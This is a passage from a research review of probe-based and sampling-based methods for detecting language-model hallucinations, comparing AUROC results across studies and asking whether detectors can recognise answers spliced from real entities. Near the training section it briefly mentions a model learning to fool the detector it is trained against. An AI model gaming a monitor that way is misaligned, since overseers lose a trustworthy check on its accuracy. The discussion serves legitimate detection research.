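These figures come from the best layer in each model, and searching many layers can produce a good score by luck. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the search, the best layer still reached about 0.70 to 0.74 in the top 5% of trials. The scores in the first two rows are well above that level, but some in the last row are not.

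The detectors mainly respond to familiarity, not existence. An obscure real athlete looks much more like an invented athlete than like a famous one.

A familiar name also didn't guarantee a correct answer. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them. Under strict grading, the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 athletes, even though a probe could separate their names from invented ones almost perfectly. The largest model got all five right for 19 athletes. More lenient grading raised these counts to 6 and 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

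Among the famous athletes, the spread of activity separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.78 in the comparisons with enough data. Trained probes scored from 0.58 to 0.93. The 0.93 came from a comparison that included only nine athletes with wrong answers, so it is weak evidence that the probe could detect errors.

Semantic entropy uses the answers themselves. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

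semantic entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

where each *q* is the share of answers in one group. Five identical answers give zero, and five different ones give the maximum. In the Bielik study, this method predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. That test included obscure and invented athletes, though, while the test of the other detectors used only famous ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

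The graded-familiarity study, which included the Gemma 4 steering experiment, offers a fairer comparison. Brzezinka compared the methods on the same real entities in four models.

| Model | Real or invented name: probe | Wrong or right answer: probe | Wrong or right answer: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
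| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The probe was trained to separate real names from invented ones, and it did that consistently. It was much less consistent at predicting wrong answers, scoring 0.91 on Qwen3 and 0.41 on Gemma. The Qwen3 score is uncertain because the model was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities. The Gemma score is misleading because Gemma often declined to answer questions about unfamiliar people, and the judge usually counted a refusal as correct.

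### What familiarity means for a near-copy

A reading that marked "20 Angry Men" as unfamiliar would be a useful warning, but an obscure real film could produce the same reading. A reading that marked the title as familiar would be worse than no reading, because it would make a system more likely to answer.

Brzezinka gives "Roman Lewandowicz" as an example of the style of invented name used in the Bielik study and writes that the detector can identify this person as unknown to the model. The name resembles Robert Lewandowski's, making it a rare example of a near-copy in this research. However, the published scores average over all the invented names, and Brzezinka checked those names for how easily people might confuse them with real ones, which may have removed the closest copies.

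Brzezinka's graded study suggests a further difficulty, which is that the familiarity score tracks an entity's popularity more closely in some models than in others. The study used 1,200 real Polish entities, ranging from the most viewed on Polish Wikipedia to the least, and 240 invented ones. In the Bielik and PLLuM models, the score rose with page views, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation never exceeded 0.11.

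Training on Polish text probably explains much of the difference. Two PLLuM models are general models that their developers trained further on Polish text. After this training, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other.

If familiarity is a matter of degree, a near-copy of a very famous title might get the same score as a moderately famous real film. No threshold could then accept the real film and reject the copy.

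### Predicting a wrong answer from the question

A probe can try to predict directly whether the coming answer will be wrong, instead of measuring familiarity. According to Brzezinka, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) did this from the question alone, using linear probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The uncertainty feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma also works before the model answers, as do the overshadowing tests by Zhang and colleagues, which predict errors by deleting words from the question.

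Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried to make such probes more sensitive. They insert a few extra vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning, which occupy token positions but don't correspond to words. They train these vectors together with the probe and leave the model's weights unchanged. The trained vectors change how the model processes the question, making errors easier for the probe to detect.

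Mrykhin and Malykh tested the method on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. The table shows AUROCs from two tests. In the first, training and test questions came from the same dataset, and readings were taken near the end of the finished answer. In the second, probes were trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third. The two tests used different models.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same dataset (Qwen3 32B) | PEP, same dataset (Qwen3 32B) | Ordinary probe, unseen dataset (Gemma 3 12B) | PEP, unseen dataset (Gemma 3 12B) |
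|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The method also worked before the model answered. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, a prompt embedding probe given only the question beat an ordinary probe given both the question and the answer.

On unseen datasets, both kinds of probe performed close to chance. Mistakes in arithmetic have little to do with whether a name is familiar, so a probe trained on them may learn nothing useful about trivia. Moving from real films to invented ones would be a smaller change, but a probe trained on real films would still need to be tested on invented ones such as "20 Angry Men" before anyone could assume it works.

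Attention provides another signal before the model answers. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues as showing that a lack of attention to an entity's tokens indicates a lack of knowledge about it. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma, where heads that extract facts attended less to unknown names.

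In the Bielik study, the spread of attention at the end of the question distinguished famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.99. The signal came from many attention heads, and only one or two in each model were among the 20 best for all four kinds of entity.

Strong attention to "20 Angry Men" would be compatible with a splice, but a real film that the model knows would attract it too.

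### During the answer

Long answers mix true and false details, so one score for the whole question isn't enough. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes. In the simplest version, the score is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where *h* is the token's hidden state, *w* and *b* are the probe's weights, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens.

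The probe needs the hidden state of a token that the model has already chosen, so its warning comes only after the false detail has begun. The warning could still stop an answer between "Sidney" and "Lumet", and a system that holds back a few words could keep the whole name from the user.

To create training data, Obeso and colleagues asked models for detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test, Claude found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details, so the probes were trained on fairly noisy labels.

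The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe comes with small adapters that change the model's processing. The last column gives the share of false details that each method caught while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Probe with adapters, AUROC | False details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
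| Long medical answers, not used in training | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |

The medical result shows that these probes can transfer to a new subject when the form of the answer stays similar. Answer length mattered more than subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

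A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. Suppose an answer contains 100 details and 20 are false. A detector that catches 70% of the false details and flags 10% of the true ones would correctly flag 14 details, wrongly flag 8, and miss 6 false ones.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer whenever a token's score was too high. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping answers this way raised the share of correct answers among those it completed. But reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also stopped about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical for ordinary use.

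Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks for details that are false in their own right, such as a made-up name, while many errors link real things incorrectly. The splice is one of these errors, since Sidney Lumet is real and only his link to "20 Angry Men" is false. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase when it couldn't assign an error to one name, so the probes had some examples of false links. Obeso and colleagues don't report a separate score for false links.

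Their results also cast doubt on whether these probes detect how an error arose. A probe attached to one model could find errors in text written by another, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. The reading model hadn't made the mistakes, so its hidden states couldn't contain a trace of how they arose. The probe must largely have relied on how that model represented the finished text.

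More elaborate probes have brought modest or uncertain gains. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reported that AUROC on long answers rose from 0.90 to 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, however, the network caught 70% of false details and the linear probe caught 69%. Their accuracy figures for this test are identical to their AUROCs, which suggests a reporting error. Suresh and colleagues combined hidden states from every layer at the end of the answer. This usually helped, but on the most likely answers from Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.69, while a simple measure of uncertainty in the output scored 0.70.

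The main advantage of probes is that they need little computation. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested them on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that need many sampled answers, with up to 100 times less computation.

### Training a model on a probe's score

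A detector that takes little compute can also be used to train the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to deal with its own false claims. The work comes from Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false. If the claim is probably false, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes then score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce responses that score well.

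With the whole system running, hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 13 points came from retractions and corrections of individual claims.
- 35 points came from inserting these repairs into the answer, which led the model to make fewer errors in the text that followed.

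Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the detector while the model answers. The full result also required the model to write 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim so that the probes could help choose one. The original model achieved roughly half the reduction with the same detector and inserted repairs but no additional training.

The detector caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and about 85% of its warnings were right. The model corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly.

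Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing the rewards for 300 training steps at about $3,800, and estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. However, Gemini labelled the data used to train the probes and also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its judgements could affect both.

The side effects were small. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it hadn't improved just by becoming vaguer. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while scores on nine other tests changed by a point or less. Repeated repairs occasionally made an answer incoherent.

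Training on a detector's score could teach a model to fool the detector instead of being accurate. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes chose equally good repairs after training as before training, but the researchers note that longer training might change this.

For an invented film, a retraction is the only right response because there is no correct answer to give. Prasad and colleagues steered the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. That ratio may suit questions about real things, which usually have a correct answer, but a model trained for invented entities would need to retract far more often.

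### Sorting answers by their cause

*Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating kinds of error, but its method requires the finished answer. It sorts answers into three groups. Aligned answers agree with the model's knowledge, misaligned answers contradict it, and fabricated answers concern things outside it.

Their method, SHINE, adds random noise to the names in the question and answer, much as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. It then compares the model's probabilities for each word of the answer before and after. If P is the original set of probabilities and Q the set after adding noise, the overall change is

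KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(word) × log[P(word) / Q(word)]

This measure is zero if the noise changes nothing. The noise should change an answer a lot if it depends on facts about the name, but only a little if the model has made up an answer that would suit almost any name. In a pilot with 12 answers of each kind, the average change was 0.92 for aligned answers, 1.36 for misaligned ones and 0.21 for fabricated ones.

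SHINE classifies an answer as fabricated if the noise causes only a small change. For the rest, it checks whether the noise made the answer's words more or less likely. The words of a true answer usually become less likely, while some words of a misaligned answer become more likely. If the result is unclear, SHINE samples more answers and checks whether they agree. The table shows how many biographies it classified correctly.

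| Model | Aligned | Misaligned | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 82% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 76% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 88% | 95% |

The fabricated biographies are directly relevant because they were about fake people. But Lee and colleagues put every answer about a fake person in the same group, whether it contained a typical guess or a real person's career.

SHINE might well misclassify a splice as an aligned answer. In the earlier film calculation, Lumet's probability is 0.76 for "20 Angry Men". If noise made the title resemble no stored film, his probability would fall to 0.08, and the KL change would be about 1.4. The title would seem to affect the answer, and "Lumet" would become less likely, as with an aligned answer. A typical guess about a title unlike any real one would start at 0.08 and stay there, so the KL change would be zero and SHINE would correctly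 classify the guess as fabricated.

This weakness could be useful when a researcher already knows that a name is invented, because a large change would show that the answer depends on that particular name. That wouldn't prove a splice, because a French-sounding name could lead to a French birthplace without any donor. In tests on fake biographies and questions about fictional things, SHINE labelled between 1% and 12% of fabricated answers as aligned. Those answers would be a good place to look for donors, but Lee and colleagues don't report whether any contained another entity's facts.

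### What near-perfect scores can hide

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, using HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs true and false answers to the same questions. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 in all three models, which is high enough to raise suspicion about the test itself.

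However, the benchmark supplied these answers, not the models, and it included a passage of evidence with each question. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the supplied answer. It could have learned to detect a clash between the answer and the passage, or to recognise the style or length of HaluEval's false answers, which a GPT-style model wrote. Neither cue would help when a model is asked about an invented film without a passage.

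Results from the first layer give another reason for caution. On HaluEval, which supplies a passage, the spread of attention in that layer separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94, but the signal was much weaker on the other datasets, which have no passage. Aiersilan suggests that attention focuses on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. Length could also contribute, since longer text gives attention more tokens to spread over.

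The 400 statements in Aiersilan's artificial dataset come from only 78 facts, such as the capital of France, so many facts probably appear in both the training and test statements. A probe could score close to 1.00 by memorizing them. Aiersilan tested each probe only on statements from the same dataset it was trained on.

The same study is weak evidence against methods based on sampling, even though their AUROCs were no higher than 0.54. Those methods sampled new answers to each question and ignored the supplied answer, so they could measure whether a model was uncertain about the question but not whether the supplied answer was true. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch.

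Familiarity probes can also rely on shortcuts such as spelling. In the graded study, a classifier given only the letters of a name, with no access to a language model, separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.79. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.93, so they detected more than spelling, but less than their scores alone suggest.

Probes can also learn the wording of a question. In the Bielik study, questions about people began with the Polish for "Who is" and questions about cities with the Polish for "What is". A probe trained on cities scored as low as 0.64 on athletes. When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities, but in the larger models, probes trained on cities still transferred less well to writers.

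Changing the language of the question hurt the probes less. Probes trained on Polish questions kept at least 96% of their AUROC on English questions about the same famous and invented names, and vice versa. On names they hadn't seen in training, probes for the Bielik models kept at least 98%, but those for two Gemma 4 models kept only 74% to 93%. Part of what the Gemma probes learned therefore seems specific to the training names.

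### Recognising a splice and naming its donor

None of these detectors distinguishes a splice from a typical guess or identifies a donor, because their training labels don't contain that information. An answer gets the same label, "false" or "invented", whether the model took Lumet from "12 Angry Men" or picked a director at random.

Methods that look for disagreement between answers may even work worst on splices. In the film calculation, the entropy over possible directors is 0.19 for the real title, 1.04 for the splice "20 Angry Men" and 2.48 for an invented title unlike any real one. The splice's entropy is closer to the real title's than to the invented title's.

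Lee and colleagues report that Llama 2, when asked which tennis champion is the child of Melanie Molitor, wrongly answered "Serena Williams" ten times out of ten. Every method they compared except SHINE accepted the answer. The example shows how a consistent wrong answer can pass a consistency check, though it isn't a splice, because Molitor is a real person.

A detector for splices would need different training data. If researchers traced answers about PhantomBench's invented names to the real names the facts came from, they could train a probe to separate splices from other wrong answers. They would have to keep some invented names and their likely donors out of the training set, or the probe might only learn to recognise a few famous donors.

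One way to also identify the donor would be to compare the hidden state at the end of the invented name with the states for a list of real candidates, then suppress the closest match and see whether the answer changes. This could work for a near-copy such as "20 Angry Men". It would probably fail for the invented protein that Llama described as RuBisCO, because the protein's name gives little reason to include RuBisCO on the list.

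### False alarms on rare real names

Users also ask about many real things that the model barely knows, and any such detector could wrongly flag some of these as invented. Suppose users ask about 1,000 unfamiliar names, of which 950 are rare but real and 50 are invented. A detector that caught 70% of the invented names and wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones would raise 35 correct warnings and 95 false ones.

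The harm would depend on what the system did next. Telling someone that a small company or a little-known film doesn't exist would add a new false claim. Saying that the model doesn't know would usually do little harm, because its answers about such things are often wrong. In the graded study, Bielik 11B answered correctly only 6% of the time about the least-viewed tenth of real entities, compared with 68% for the most-viewed tenth. A web search could help more than a refusal if the system checks that the page it finds is about the same thing.

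A model's refusal to answer is a poor sign that something doesn't exist. Brzezinka found that Gemma 4 12B, before any steering, declined 64% of questions about invented athletes and 81% of questions about obscure real ones.
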